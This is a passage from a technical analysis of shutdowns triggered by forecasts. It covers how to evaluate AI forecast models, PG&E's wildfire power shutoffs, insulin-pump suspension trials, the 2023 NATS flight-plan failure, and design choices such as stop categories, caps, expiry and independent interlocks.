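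Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested forecasts of extreme heat over land in 2022. They compared two AI models with the main European physics-based system. All three produce many forecasts at once, which gives a probability for each outcome. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based system's probabilities had implied three days ahead. For the better AI model, the ratio was about 0.97, close to the ideal of 1. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than all of the physics-based forecasts, while 9% to 17% were hotter than all of the better AI model's forecasts.

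Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion. Wessel and colleagues argue that those studies used AI models that give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, which flattens extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking depends strongly on how the models are scored. If testers look only at extremes that happened, models that frequently predict extremes have an advantage. If false alarms count more heavily than misses, the AI models usually score better. The same problem arises when a supplier tests a shutdown model only on past disasters, because a model that always raised the alarm would catch them all.

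*Beyond the record* (2026) also found that AI systems that give probabilities outperformed leading physics-based systems on events that exceeded local records, for most of the variables it examined. These results weaken the general claim that AI can't predict unprecedented events, but they don't show that a model can predict a gust on one ridge or whether that gust will bring down a wire.

Unusual conditions also include faulty inputs. The false ShakeAlert warning of December 2025 came from five bad signals, and most test data contain nothing like that. Testers have to create such cases by removing sensors, freezing readings or feeding in impossible values, and record whether the model triggers a shutdown.

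Test results also go out of date, because conditions change gradually. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, warns that models can become less accurate as new data stop resembling the training data. It also lists alarm errors that cause unnecessary downtime as a risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, an article by medical statisticians, draws the conclusion in its title from the same problem.

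### Shadow running

In shadow running, the model makes decisions on live data and the operator records them, but the model is not connected to the trip. This is the best test of the whole system because it includes the late data, broken sensors and software faults that a tidy historical file leaves out. It can also reveal timing problems. On the Chinese tokamak, the model was slow for roughly the first 200 milliseconds after startup. The team says it can avoid this delay by running the model briefly beforehand.

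Shadow running measures false alarms well because they are the more common error. It also gives cleaner evidence than live operation, since the model's decisions don't change what happens. But a short run proves little. Even a year without a false alarm is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three a year. For a wildfire model, a calm winter provides almost no evidence because the risk is concentrated in a few windy days.

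A one-year shadow run shows little about how often the model misses a needed shutdown. If the harm occurs once in ten years, the run has about a 90% chance of containing no case. Operators can partly make up for this by counting milder events, such as branches on wires, if they have reason to think the model treats them like serious ones. They also have to keep the model fixed during the run, because results from before a change describe a different model.

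### When the shutdown hides the answer

Even with inspections afterwards, an operator rarely learns what would have happened without a shutdown. These missing outcomes also distort the data for the next model.

Suppose a live power line has a 2% chance of starting a fire on any very windy day, and the utility cuts the power on all such days. The records will then show many windy days without a fire. A new model trained on these records would rate strong wind as safe, and a utility that trusted it would leave the power on. Fires would return, and the next model would again rate strong wind as dangerous.

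Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed mathematically, mainly for medicine, what happens when a model is retrained after people have begun acting on its forecasts. The first model estimates the risk when nobody acts on a forecast, but its replacement estimates the risk when people are already acting on the first model's forecasts. Under their assumptions, repeated retraining can settle on a score that matches the risk once people act on it, or alternate indefinitely between two values. They also show that a better method of building the model can give worse results in use.

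A model's accuracy once it is in use is misleading for the same reason. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes doctors who treat high-risk patients early and prevent the predicted collapse, so the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model can stay accurate while the decisions based on it do harm, and that falling accuracy can be a sign that the model is helping. A regulator who judged a shutdown model by its accuracy in use might therefore withdraw a good one.

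One remedy is a holdout set, a group of cases in which nobody acts on the model's forecasts. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose its size. A group that is too small produces a poor updated model, while a large one leaves more people without the model's protection. For power lines, a holdout would mean leaving some dangerous lines on, which would be very hard to defend on the worst days. It is easier to defend close to the action threshold, where shutting a line off and leaving it on have nearly equal expected harm. An operator could decide some of those cases at random and learn from them with little expected harm, although the people living near the lines would have good reason to want a say.

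Engineers can also include the protection that was in place as an input to the model. PG&E says its ignition model accounts for whether the fast-trip settings were on. This works because faults still occur under those settings. A full shutoff leaves no faults to learn from, so engineers should record those days as "outcome unknown", never as "safe".

### Three copies of one model

Engineers often use three sensors and trigger a shutdown only if at least two detect a fault. If each sensor gives a false reading 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, two or more will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. Three copies of one forecasting model with the same inputs make the same errors, so voting leaves the error rate at 1%.

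Most real cases fall in between. If a tenth of each device's errors come from a cause that affects all three, the combined rate is about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent errors. Three models from different companies may still use the same weather forecast, and if it puts the storm in the wrong valley, they will probably all be wrong.

Software engineers have long known that independently written versions of a program can fail together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson that showed this.

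Language models show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting didn't always select it.

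These figures come from exam-style questions, so they don't measure how often forecasting models fail together. But they show that having different suppliers is not enough reason to assume that models fail independently. Testers can measure how often forecasting models fail together by running them all on the same cases and counting how often they are wrong at the same time.

### What an approver should ask for

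Whoever approves a shutdown triggered by a forecast needs performance figures for the exact model, inputs and threshold that the operator will use. Overall accuracy or AUC can't replace any of these figures.

| Figure | How the applicant should state it |
|---|---|
| False shutdowns a year | As separate shutdowns rather than checks, for one site and for all sites together |
| Harms caught in time | As a count, such as 42 of 51, including only alarms early enough to complete the shutdown |
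| False shutdowns for each true one | Beside the highest ratio that the action threshold allows |
| Calibration near the threshold | Expected and observed events, with the number of separate storms or incidents behind them |
| Results on later years | From whole years held out of training, using forecasts issued at the time |
| Variation between training runs | The worst result as well as the best, with the threshold set afresh each time |
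| Behaviour with bad inputs | Trips and misses when sensors fail, freeze or give impossible readings |
| Shadow running | Length, number of dangerous days, alarms raised, and any changes to the model during the run |
| Shutdowns with unknown outcomes | Their number, and how the developers treated them in training |
| Errors shared with the backup | How often both were wrong on the same test cases |
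| Expiry | The date, or the change in equipment or conditions, after which the applicant must repeat the tests |

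## Cutting power on a forecast and on a fault in California

PG&E uses forecasts in two ways on the same power lines. In the worst fire weather, it shuts the lines off before any fault occurs (a forecast trip). On many more days, it switches its breakers to fast-trip settings, which cut power quickly if a fault occurs (forecast arming). The trees, wind and customers are the same for both methods, so comparing them shows how much a full shutoff adds to protection that acts only after a fault.

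### From an unusual wind to an order

Wind off the Pacific normally brings damp air to the California coast, and PG&E rarely has to cut power because of it. In July 2026, high pressure inland held the damp air back while low pressure off the coast strengthened the wind, according to PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026). Until 13 July the company had worried more about dry thunderstorms. California's guidelines call for a first notice to emergency services and other partners 48 to 72 hours before a shutoff, but PG&E missed that deadline because its models showed the danger too late. It activated its emergency centre at 6 a.m. on 14 July and approved the shutoff at 12:30 p.m. the next day.

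The procedure behind that order starts with minimum conditions, under which PG&E can cut power only if the weather is both windy and dry enough. The company checks these conditions for hexagons of land of about 0.7 km² each.

| Condition | Minimum for considering a shutoff |
|---|---|
| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph |
| Relative humidity | Below 30% |
| Moisture in dead twigs | Below 9% |
| Moisture in thicker dead branches | Below 12% |
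| Greenness of vegetation | Index below 0.36 |
| Chance that a fire, once started, becomes catastrophic | Above 0.20 |

PG&E based these values partly on the history of fires in its territory. It also tested how different criteria would have changed the number of shutoffs and of customers affected, so the minimum conditions already reflect a judgment about the disruption shutoffs cause.

Where the weather meets the minimums, PG&E considers a shutoff if its models give a high enough score for the probability of a catastrophic fire, or if simulated fires spread fast with long flames. It also takes into account dangerous trees and unrepaired equipment that inspectors have recorded near a line. More than 140 hexagons, or about 100 km² of land with overhead lines, must meet the criteria before the company treats the weather as a shutoff event.

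PG&E reviews high-voltage transmission lines separately, because shutting one off can black out places far from the fire danger. It assesses the consequences with the state's grid operator, which can take several hours.

### Three probabilities multiplied together

Machine learning enters mainly through the probability score, which combines three estimates:

chance of a catastrophic fire = chance of an outage × chance that the outage starts a fire × chance that the fire becomes catastrophic

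The first estimate comes from the outage model, which PG&E trained on data from every hour since 2008, including about 650,000 outages. Its inputs include weather, trees, equipment and each place's record of outages. PG&E trained the second model on outages since 2015 and whether each started a fire. Both models give more weight to recent years, so they can reflect new equipment or cleared trees. The third estimate depends on the weather, the terrain and how dry the vegetation is.

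Each result is tiny because it covers one hexagon for one hour. Suppose the chance of an outage is 0.5%, the chance that it starts a fire is 2% and the chance that the fire becomes catastrophic is 20%. The product is 0.002%, or one in 50,000. But a windstorm that covers 140 hexagons for 15 hours contains 2,100 of these risks, which add up to about 0.04 catastrophic fires on average. That is roughly one for every 24 such storms, or about 4% per storm, which is above the thresholds of 0.4% to 2% in the earlier examples.

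PG&E considers a shutoff when the score exceeds 6. The score is on the company's own scale and isn't a probability, so outsiders can't compare it directly with the cost-loss ratio.

Technosylva, a company that models wildfires, runs more than 100 million simulated fires a day for PG&E, covering the next five days. PG&E uses the simulations as a separate criterion where the probability score is too low to justify a shutoff, to allow for rare causes such as animals or flying debris hitting a line. The criterion applies where a simulated fire spreads faster than about 0.6 km/h with flames longer than 10 feet (3 m) within eight hours.

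This second route is close to a precautionary rule, because the thresholds for speed and flame length don't measure how likely a fire is to start.

### Who makes the decision

From 12 hours before the planned shutoff, PG&E's meteorologists rely less on forecasts and more on weather stations, satellites and cameras. The lead meteorologist summarises the evidence for an officer-in-charge, who decides whether to cut power. In the company's flowchart, meeting any one of the further criteria leads to a shutoff, but in the accompanying text PG&E says no single criterion requires a shutoff. The thresholds therefore guide the officer's judgment.

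The officer also hears from outside forecasters, who in July only partly agreed with PG&E. A federal fire-weather centre rated the risk high in Marin County and the inland East Bay, and the National Weather Service's office near Los Angeles issued a red flag warning for part of Santa Barbara County. The Service's Hanford and Monterey offices mentioned elevated fire conditions but decided not to issue a watch or warning. Outside agreement is a useful check on a company's models, but not a fully independent one, because the forecasters may use some of the same weather data.

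PG&E also reduced the size of the shutoff by rerouting power, dividing circuits and bringing in generators. It estimates that these measures kept power on for 22,784 customers, more than four times the 5,186 who lost it. The number of customers who lose power depends on the layout of the grid as well as on the forecast.

### A ratio above one

Before ordering a shutoff, PG&E uses a risk-benefit tool that divides the shutoff's expected benefit by the harm it would do. A ratio above one supports the shutoff. In July, all 24 distribution circuits under consideration had ratios above one, as did one of the two transmission lines. The other line had no customers of its own and no data on wildfire consequences, but PG&E included it because it depended on the first line.

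The tool converts deaths, lost service and money into one scale.

| Harm | From a wildfire | From a shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | The largest population that simulated fires reach, times a fatality rate | A rate per million customer-minutes without power, estimated from past outages |
| Lost service | Not counted | Customers times minutes, with extra weight for critical customers |
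| Money | The largest number of buildings that simulated fires reach, times a cost per building | The cost of carrying out the shutoff, plus a standard cost per customer |

The past outages include New York's 2003 blackout and PG&E's shutoffs from 2019 to 2021, so the rate may be too high for a small shutoff with a day's notice.

The wildfire side has a more serious gap. The inputs PG&E lists for the tool describe what a simulated fire would do, but don't include the probability that the line will start one. The full method, which PG&E sets out in other regulatory filings, may include that probability. If it doesn't, a ratio above one means only that a fire would be worse than a shutoff. That is true of almost any serious fire, however unlikely, so the tool would not be applying the cost-loss rule.

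The ratio is also higher because it uses the largest population and number of buildings that simulated fires reach, and lower because each simulation stops after eight hours, while the worst fires burn for days. PG&E says the eight-hour limit can significantly understate the danger, so the lead meteorologist may still recommend a shutoff when the ratio is below one.

The ratio also isn't an independent check, because its benefit is calculated from the same simulated fires that can bring a circuit into the shutoff under the second route. An error in those simulations would affect both the choice of circuits and the ratio.

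The benefit credited to a shutoff also depends on the alternatives it is compared with. PG&E gives extra tree clearance and switching off the devices that automatically restore power after a fault as examples of alternatives that would not have reduced the danger enough. It doesn't mention the more sensitive breaker settings among these examples, although the model of ignitions takes them into account. Under the extended cost-loss rule, a shutoff should get credit only for the fires that those settings would not prevent.

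### Five damaged places in June, none in July

Weather stations near the July shutoff recorded gusts up to 55 mph. When the wind dropped the next morning, crews patrolled the lines and found no damage or hazards. PG&E restored power in 3.6 hours on average.

The strong gusts show that the forecast wind did arrive, and PG&E files the forecast and measured weather for each circuit, so this part of the forecast can be tested. The patrols partly test whether the wind would damage the lines. But wires that blow together can throw sparks if they are live, and with the power off they swing apart again and leave no trace for a patrol to find. There is no test of whether a fault would have started a fire or how far the fire would have spread.

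PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2026) for the previous month's shutoff, on 10 and 11 June, describes dry north winds that the company's meteorologists saw coming four days ahead. PG&E cut power to 4,256 customers and this time found five damaged places: a broken conductor, a broken insulator and three broken tie wires, which fasten a line to its insulators.

PG&E published a simulated fire for each of the five, to show what might have happened if the power had stayed on. The simulations help estimate the possible loss, but because each one starts with a fire already burning, they don't show how likely a broken tie wire was to start a fire.

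In June, there were five damaged places on 22 distribution circuits. At the same rate, the 16 circuits cut in July would have had three or four, and the chance of finding none would have been about 3% if each piece of damage were independent. July's wind therefore probably did less harm to the lines than June's. This difference is a reason to check how the models handle this kind of wind, but it doesn't show that the July shutoff was a mistake, since most justified shutoffs prevent no fire.

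After the much larger shutoff of 2019, inspectors found about 0.55 instances of wind damage per thousand customers. The rate was 1.2 in June 2026 and zero in July, or 0.53 for the two months combined, almost the same as in 2019. The five instances in 2026 are far too few to show whether PG&E has become better at choosing which lines to cut, and the rate per customer is a rough measure because customers per mile of line vary widely. But the difference between June and July shows why a regulator should judge a rule over many shutoffs rather than one at a time.

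### Letting the fault decide

PG&E rates the fire danger on each circuit from R1 to R5, with R5-Plus as the highest level. It generally turns on the fast-trip settings at R3 and above, and typically shuts off power at R5-Plus. During the 2022 fire season, from May to October, the settings were on for about 60% of circuit-days (one circuit on one day), which is more often than any utility could cut the power.

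Warner and colleagues studied how many fires the settings prevent, in a paper that later appeared in revised form in *Nature Climate Change*. They compared dangerous days in 2022 and 2023 with equally dangerous days before the settings existed. They couldn't compare circuits with and without the settings in the same fire season, because PG&E used them across its whole high-risk area in both years.

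To identify the earlier days when PG&E would have switched the settings on, the study used 997 of the company's own danger ratings to train a model that predicted the rest from weather, vegetation and terrain. In a check against the 2022 season, the model estimated that the settings were on for 62% of circuit-days, close to PG&E's own figure.

A second model estimated the chance that each circuit would start a fire if PG&E had taken no special measures. The researchers used it to match circuits where PG&E had cleared many trees with similar circuits where it had not, so that they could separate the effect of the settings from that of tree clearance. Over 278,048 circuit-days of high danger, this comparison gave the estimate cited earlier of an 82% reduction in ignitions, with an interval of 67% to 90%. Extensive tree clearance cut ignitions by 48%, with a much wider interval of 3% to 73%.

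Vegetation was slightly less dry on the days after 2021 than on the days before, although the model's overall estimate of ignition risk was nearly the same. The confidence interval does not account for errors in the model itself.

The calculated reduction was 96% with one matched circuit instead of two, but only 32% across all high-risk circuits and all days, with an interval that included zero. Including safe days probably hides much of the effect, since PG&E uses the settings when fires are most likely. Warner's earlier estimate, in *Adapting to Wildfire Risk in the California Electric Power Sector* (2024), was 72%, with an interval of 54% to 83%. There is good evidence for a large reduction on dangerous days, but 82% is a rough estimate of its size.

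The 100% figure for shutoffs comes from Warner and colleagues' assumption that vegetation can't start a fire on a dead line. They report that the record of ignitions is consistent with this, but the assumption leaves out fires that start when the utility restores power too early or when a customer uses a generator or candles unsafely. The 82% figure for fast-trip settings was measured, though it has the usual flaws of a measurement.

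### What it costs to save a building

Warner and colleagues compared the measures by their estimated cost per building saved from fire. They included the cost of lost electricity, which they put at $2.40 an hour for an ordinary home and $80 an hour for a home with electric medical equipment.

| Measure | Reduction in ignitions from vegetation | Cost before counting outages | Cost per building saved |
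|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% on high-risk days | About $25 per customer-hour of outage | Much lower than undergrounding or tree clearance |
| Fast-trip settings with shutoffs | Shutoffs assumed to prevent all | About $10 more for each customer-hour of shutoff | Lower than undergrounding |
| Burying lines | Assumed to prevent all | About $3 million per mile | Lower than tree clearance |
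| Extensive tree clearance | 48% on high-risk days | About $250,000 per mile | Highest |

Burying lines costs twelve times as much per mile as clearing trees but less per building saved, because trees grow back and a buried line should last about 40 years. Fast-trip settings cost even less per building saved because they mostly use equipment already on the lines. PG&E spends about $150 million a year on them, largely to send crews to inspect a line after each outage. The outages total six million customer-hours, which adds about $60 million at an average of roughly $10 per customer-hour.

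Fast-trip settings also weaken the case for burying lines. With the settings in use, each buried mile prevents fewer fires, so the cost per building saved rises about fourfold. PG&E plans to bury 10,000 miles of lines. Warner and colleagues estimate that fast-trip settings and shutoffs together could reduce the risk to buildings as much as that plan would, with little or no burying, and save about $30 billion.

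These estimates cover only buildings, not deaths, smoke or forest damage. They also depend heavily on a few disasters. The Camp Fire alone caused about two thirds of the building losses linked to PG&E's equipment in the study period.

The figures for shutoffs are the weakest. Warner's earlier work left out their cost-effectiveness because he lacked confidence in the reported costs. The later study includes it but omits 2019, when PG&E cut power far more widely than it has since, so the study's ranking applies to the smaller shutoffs of recent years. The ranking also doesn't account for some communities having far more outages than others.

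### What a shutoff adds on the worst days

Fast-trip settings fail to prevent about 18% of the ignitions. Some faults draw too little current for even a sensitive breaker to detect, and others may start a fire before the breaker opens. The remaining fires matter most on the worst days because a few large fires do most of the damage. In the historical data that Warner and colleagues used, about 0.5% of ignitions grew beyond 10,000 acres. Given the average fire sizes in the study, these fires account for nearly four fifths of the expected area burned.

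If each customer in the July shutoff lost power for 20 hours, at $10 an hour for the lost electricity and $10 for carrying out the shutoff, the total cost was roughly $2 million.

On the high-risk days in the matched sample, the average circuit had a 0.21% chance of starting a fire without any protection. Sixteen such circuits would start an average of 0.034 fires without protection and 0.006 with fast-trip settings. If 20% of those fires became catastrophic, shutting off circuits that already had fast-trip settings would prevent about one catastrophic fire per 830 shutoffs. The shutoffs would break even only if such a fire cost $1.7 billion.

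On a day ten times as dangerous, it would prevent one in 83, and the break-even loss would fall to about $170 million, far less than many wildfires have cost. PG&E's practice of arming the breakers on most days of the fire season and cutting the power on a few therefore makes sense, at least broadly. This conclusion depends on the assumed 20% and on whether the company can tell a day that is ten times as dangerous from an ordinary dangerous one.

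The calculation may also understate what a shutoff adds. The 82% is an average over all days rated R3 or higher, and the study doesn't give a separate figure for R5-Plus days. In very strong wind, several branches may hit a line within minutes, and a fire that starts before the breaker opens will spread faster. If the settings prevented only 60% of ignitions on such a day, 40% would be left for a shutoff to prevent, more than twice the 18% that the average implies.

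### Sensors on the line

Better detection could narrow the gap between the two methods. In 2026, Gridware, which sells sensors for power lines, announced the results of a study with Cody Warner, the lead author of the fast-trip research. While fast-trip settings were on, circuits with the sensors had a further 48% fewer ignitions. The company attributes this to the sensors detecting faults that draw too little current to trip the breaker.

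The study applied difference-in-differences to PG&E's records from 2022 to 2025. This method takes the change in ignitions on circuits that received sensors and subtracts the change on similar circuits that did not. That removes the effect of a wet year, or of any other change that affected both groups equally, but not the effect of something PG&E did only on the circuits with sensors, such as extra inspections.

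If both results hold, fast-trip settings leave 18% of ignitions and the sensors cut that to about 9%. A shutoff would then prevent about half as many fires for the same cost. In the very dangerous day example, the break-even loss would rise from about $170 million to $330 million, so fewer forecasts would justify a shutoff.

Gridware also reports that adding its sensors to measures such as fast-trip settings returns 13.4 times the sensors' cost on PG&E's 80 riskiest circuits, which have more than 5,000 miles of line. The company has an interest in a high figure, and it gives no margin of error for the 48% in its announcement. That margin would be wide because ignitions are rare. The return would presumably be lower on less dangerous lines, where there are fewer fires to prevent.

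Customers may benefit even where the effect on fires is small. The sensors help crews find faults, and Gridware reports that outages were typically 16% shorter with them. Long patrols are one of the main drawbacks of fast-trip settings, so shortening them would make it easier to keep the settings sensitive.

### Insulin pumps, where researchers can test both

Insulin pumps are a comparable case with much better evidence. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can cause confusion, seizures or death, especially during sleep. Some pumps receive readings from a glucose sensor under the skin and can stop the insulin automatically. One kind does so when the measured glucose falls to a set limit, like a measured-fault trip, while another does so when a program predicts that glucose will soon be too low, which is a forecast trip.

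*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) tested insulin pumps that stop when measured glucose falls to a set limit. For three months, half of the 247 participants used these pumps, while the others used sensors and pumps without the automatic stop. Episodes of low glucose at night were about 32% less frequent with the automatic stop. Four people in the comparison group had a severe episode, and nobody with the automatic stop did.

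Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues (2014) tested a system that stops an insulin pump when it predicts low glucose, in *A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes*. They had 45 people use the system at home and decided at random each night whether it could stop the pump. Over 1,912 nights, glucose fell to 60 mg/dL or lower on 33% of nights when the system could not stop the pump and 21% of nights when it could.

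The trial also measured the effects of stopping insulin too often. Glucose was above 180 mg/dL on 27% of mornings after the system had been on, compared with 21% of other mornings. For every two nights of low glucose that the system prevented, there was about one extra morning of high glucose. For most people the benefit outweighs the harm, since a moderately high morning reading is much less dangerous than a severe low during sleep. Dangerous acids, which can build up in the blood when insulin stops for too long, were rare with or without the system.

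Neither trial directly compared stopping on a prediction with stopping at a measured limit, and they counted low glucose differently, so the two reductions don't show which kind of pump is better. But researchers in both trials could measure the effect of the automatic stop by leaving it off for some people or on some nights, which would be hard to defend with dangerous power lines. A mistaken stop also did little harm, because the pump could resume within hours and the sensor kept measuring throughout, whereas PG&E has to patrol a line before restoring power.

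## How to design a shutdown that a forecast can trigger

The insulin pump tolerates mistaken stops, and designers can make other systems more tolerant of them by choosing how the equipment stops, how much of it stops and what ends the stop.

### What designers can borrow from the emergency stop

The most familiar protective shutdown is the red emergency stop button on a machine. The 2006 edition of its international standard, ISO 13850, required that a single human action start the stop (ISO, 2006). The 2015 edition excludes machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, according to the scope published by ANSI, a US standards body. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a guide from the supplier Motor Control Warehouse, describes the button as a "complementary protective measure", meaning a backup for emergencies rather than the main protection.

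A forecast trip isn't an emergency stop in this sense because nobody triggers it by hand, and a machine with a forecast trip still needs an emergency stop button. But designers can use the three stop categories that another standard, IEC 60204-1, defines for machines.

| Category | How the machine stops | When it suits a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled | There is no time for a controlled stop |
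| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | There is time, and leaving the power on would be dangerous |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | The danger comes from the movement, or the machine needs power to stay safe |

A Category 1 stop is usually the best choice when a forecast triggers the shutdown. Nothing has failed yet, so the brakes, pumps and controls can still bring the equipment to an orderly stop. A utility can do something similar with a power line by rerouting power and starting generators before it opens the breaker. If the harm arrives before the stop is complete, the measured-fault trip can still cut the power.

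Category 2 is attractive because many forecast trips will be false, and a machine that still has power can restart quickly. *Stop Categories*, an article on machine safety, notes that the standards allow category 2 for normal stops but not for emergency stops, since live equipment can still hurt people. A designer could use category 2 for forecast trips and keep category 0 or 1 for the emergency button and measured faults.

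### When "off" is not the safe state

Cutting the power can create a new danger. A robot arm or press that moves vertically may fall when its motor loses power, so it needs a mechanical brake. Air traffic control is harder to shut down safely because it can't stop while aircraft are in the air.

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that processes flight plans for Britain's air traffic controllers halted itself. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris, whose plan was valid. The software searched the plan for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two points because the airline's original plan didn't include them, then accepted the code DVL, for Deauville in France. In the original plan, DVL stood for Devil's Lake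 in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it.

The software classed this as a critical error and went into maintenance mode to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and halted too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the system handles 700 to 800 an hour at busy times. Controllers could use stored data for the next four hours, but it became less accurate as flights changed. NATS, the company that runs the service, limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. It lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations, and probably cost £75 million to £100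 million in total.

Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The halt kept bad data from controllers, as its designers intended, and the reduced flow of aircraft was a safe state for the service as a whole. But reaching that state took staff, stored data and several hours of careful work. A designer who had considered only the software would have treated "off" as the safe state and overlooked most of what the service needed to operate safely.

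NATS defended the design by arguing that the software could not tell whether one flight plan was faulty or many. The independent panel concluded, however, that the system should have dealt better with data that would make it halt, for example by setting the plan aside. The manufacturer agreed, in hindsight, that the design should have kept the plan from reaching the backup. NATS had specified how to handle duplicate codes, but the programmers missed that part of the logic.

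The system had processed more than 15 million plans without this case arising. Even that record shows, with 95% confidence, only that such failures occur less than about once in 5 million plans, which is about 260 days of traffic at 800 plans an hour.

This trip responded to data that looked corrupt, not to a forecast, but designers of forecast-triggered trips face the same choices about how much to stop, what the backup shares with the main system, and how to restart.

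### Milder steps before a full stop

An operator who can only stop everything or do nothing will stop everything too often. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a forecast concerns a possible loss of $100 million, and the operator can respond in four ways.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Probability at which it beats the milder step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm the fault protection | $10,000 | 50% | 0.02% |
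| Slow down | $100,000 | 70% | 0.45% |
| Shut down part | $500,000 | 85% | 2.7% |
| Stop everything | $2 million | 95% | 15% |

Each threshold is the extra cost of a step divided by the extra loss it averts. Going from a partial to a full shutdown costs another $1.5 million and averts another $10 million of the loss, so it is worth the cost when the forecast probability is above 15%. If a full shutdown were the only response, it would be worth the cost from 2.1%. The milder steps therefore make full shutdowns much rarer while still giving the operator some protection at lower probabilities.

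These steps help only if there is time for them. A train with 20 seconds of warning should brake fully at once. Each step must also reduce the danger, and it isn't always obvious which steps do. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, describe a simulated chemical plant whose reactor needs heat to run. When the reactor's pressure reaches 4.00 bar, the protection system stops the heating and opens the vents but keeps the feed flowing, because the incoming liquid absorbs heat. It cuts the feed to 40% and stops the plant only if the pressure reaches 4.35 bar. Someone who assumed that reducing any input makes a plant safer might have cut the feed first. Vyas and Mercangöz chose these settings for an imaginary plant and don't recommend them for a real one.

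### Limits on area and duration

A cap on how much a forecast can shut down limits the damage from a wrong one. In the air-traffic failure, stopping a single flight plan would have been enough. On a power grid, the cap should depend on how much the grid can lose at once. Suppose a grid can survive the sudden loss of 1,000 MW and 100 plants use the same model. Even with a limit of 50 MW per plant, one error could disconnect 5,000 MW. The cap therefore has to apply to the combined total for all sites that rely on the model, even if they have different owners. The operator can also disconnect plants in stages, letting the voltage settle after each one.

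In a real emergency, a cap may leave some equipment running that should stop. That equipment still has its fault protection, and a person can order a larger shutdown.

A forecast trip should also expire unless a new forecast renews it. If a new forecast arrives every hour and each can justify a two-hour stop, a single wrong forecast keeps the system down for at most two hours plus the time to restart. Without an expiry, the stop lasts until somebody notices the mistake.

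The action taken at expiry should depend on the equipment. A slowed train can speed up again automatically, but a power line may have a branch lying on it, so expiry should trigger a patrol, and the breaker should stay open until the patrol is finished.

The system must also distinguish a forecast of low risk from a missing forecast. If the model crashes during a storm, the lack of new warnings is not evidence that the wind has dropped. A reasonable response is to extend the shutdown for a fixed period, arm the fault protection and call a person. Without a time limit on the extension, a broken data link could keep the power off indefinitely.

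The forecast probability for ending a stop should be lower than the one for starting it. Engineers already build such a gap into measured-fault protection. In the simulated plant, for example, the interlock that acts at 4.00 bar can't reset until the pressure is below 3.80. If an operator stopped the equipment at 15% and restarted it as soon as the forecast fell below 15%, a forecast wavering between 14% and 16% could stop and start it every hour. Restarting below 8%, for example, would avoid most of this but would make stops somewhat longer.

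### Planning the restart before the stop

The air-traffic system stayed down for hours partly because each restart repeated the failure. Flight plans stayed in the queue until the system processed them. It never processed the faulty plan, which therefore remained at the front. Whenever engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and halted again.

The engineer on call tried to fix the system remotely, then needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. His colleagues took more than three hours to ask the in-house design expert for help, and more than four to ask the manufacturer. The manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of the call. The panel also noted that no single manager was in charge of the incident and that documents didn't clearly show how the systems were connected.

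After a forecast triggers a shutdown, the operator should find out which inputs produced the forecast before restarting the equipment. If the cause was a stuck wind gauge, the equipment will trip again as soon as the model is reconnected. The conditions for restarting should include measurements, such as wind speed and the results of a patrol, because a forecast that was wrong about the danger may also be wrong about when it ends. The operator can test the suspect input on a separate copy of the system while the service runs on its ordinary fault protection.

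Forecasts make it easier to prepare for a restart. NATS had no warning that its system would halt, but an operator who expects to shut down tomorrow can have the restart crew, the spare parts and the supplier's engineers ready.

Keeping enough staff to replace an automatic system is much more expensive. NATS estimated that 200 extra people, at £10.75 million a year, could enter about 80% of the usual flight data by hand. Even if they prevented the whole cost of a failure like this one, they would save money only if such failures happened more than once every seven to nine years. The panel accepted that a manual backup on this scale wasn't justified, but recommended that NATS look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving.

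### Keeping fault protection beyond the model's reach

The forecast will sometimes miss a fault, so the measured-fault trip has to work independently of the model. It needs its own sensors, logic and settings, and the model must have no means of changing them.

The plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated shows one way to arrange this. It makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour and has eight ordinary controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. An interlock is a fixed rule that overrides other commands when a measurement passes a limit. Language-model agents operate the plant. They can change targets, reduce production or start a spare pump, but every command passes through the interlocks before it reaches a valve. The agents cannot change the interlocks' limits or bypass them. Once an interlock has acted, it stays on until the measurement is back within bounds and someone requests a reset.

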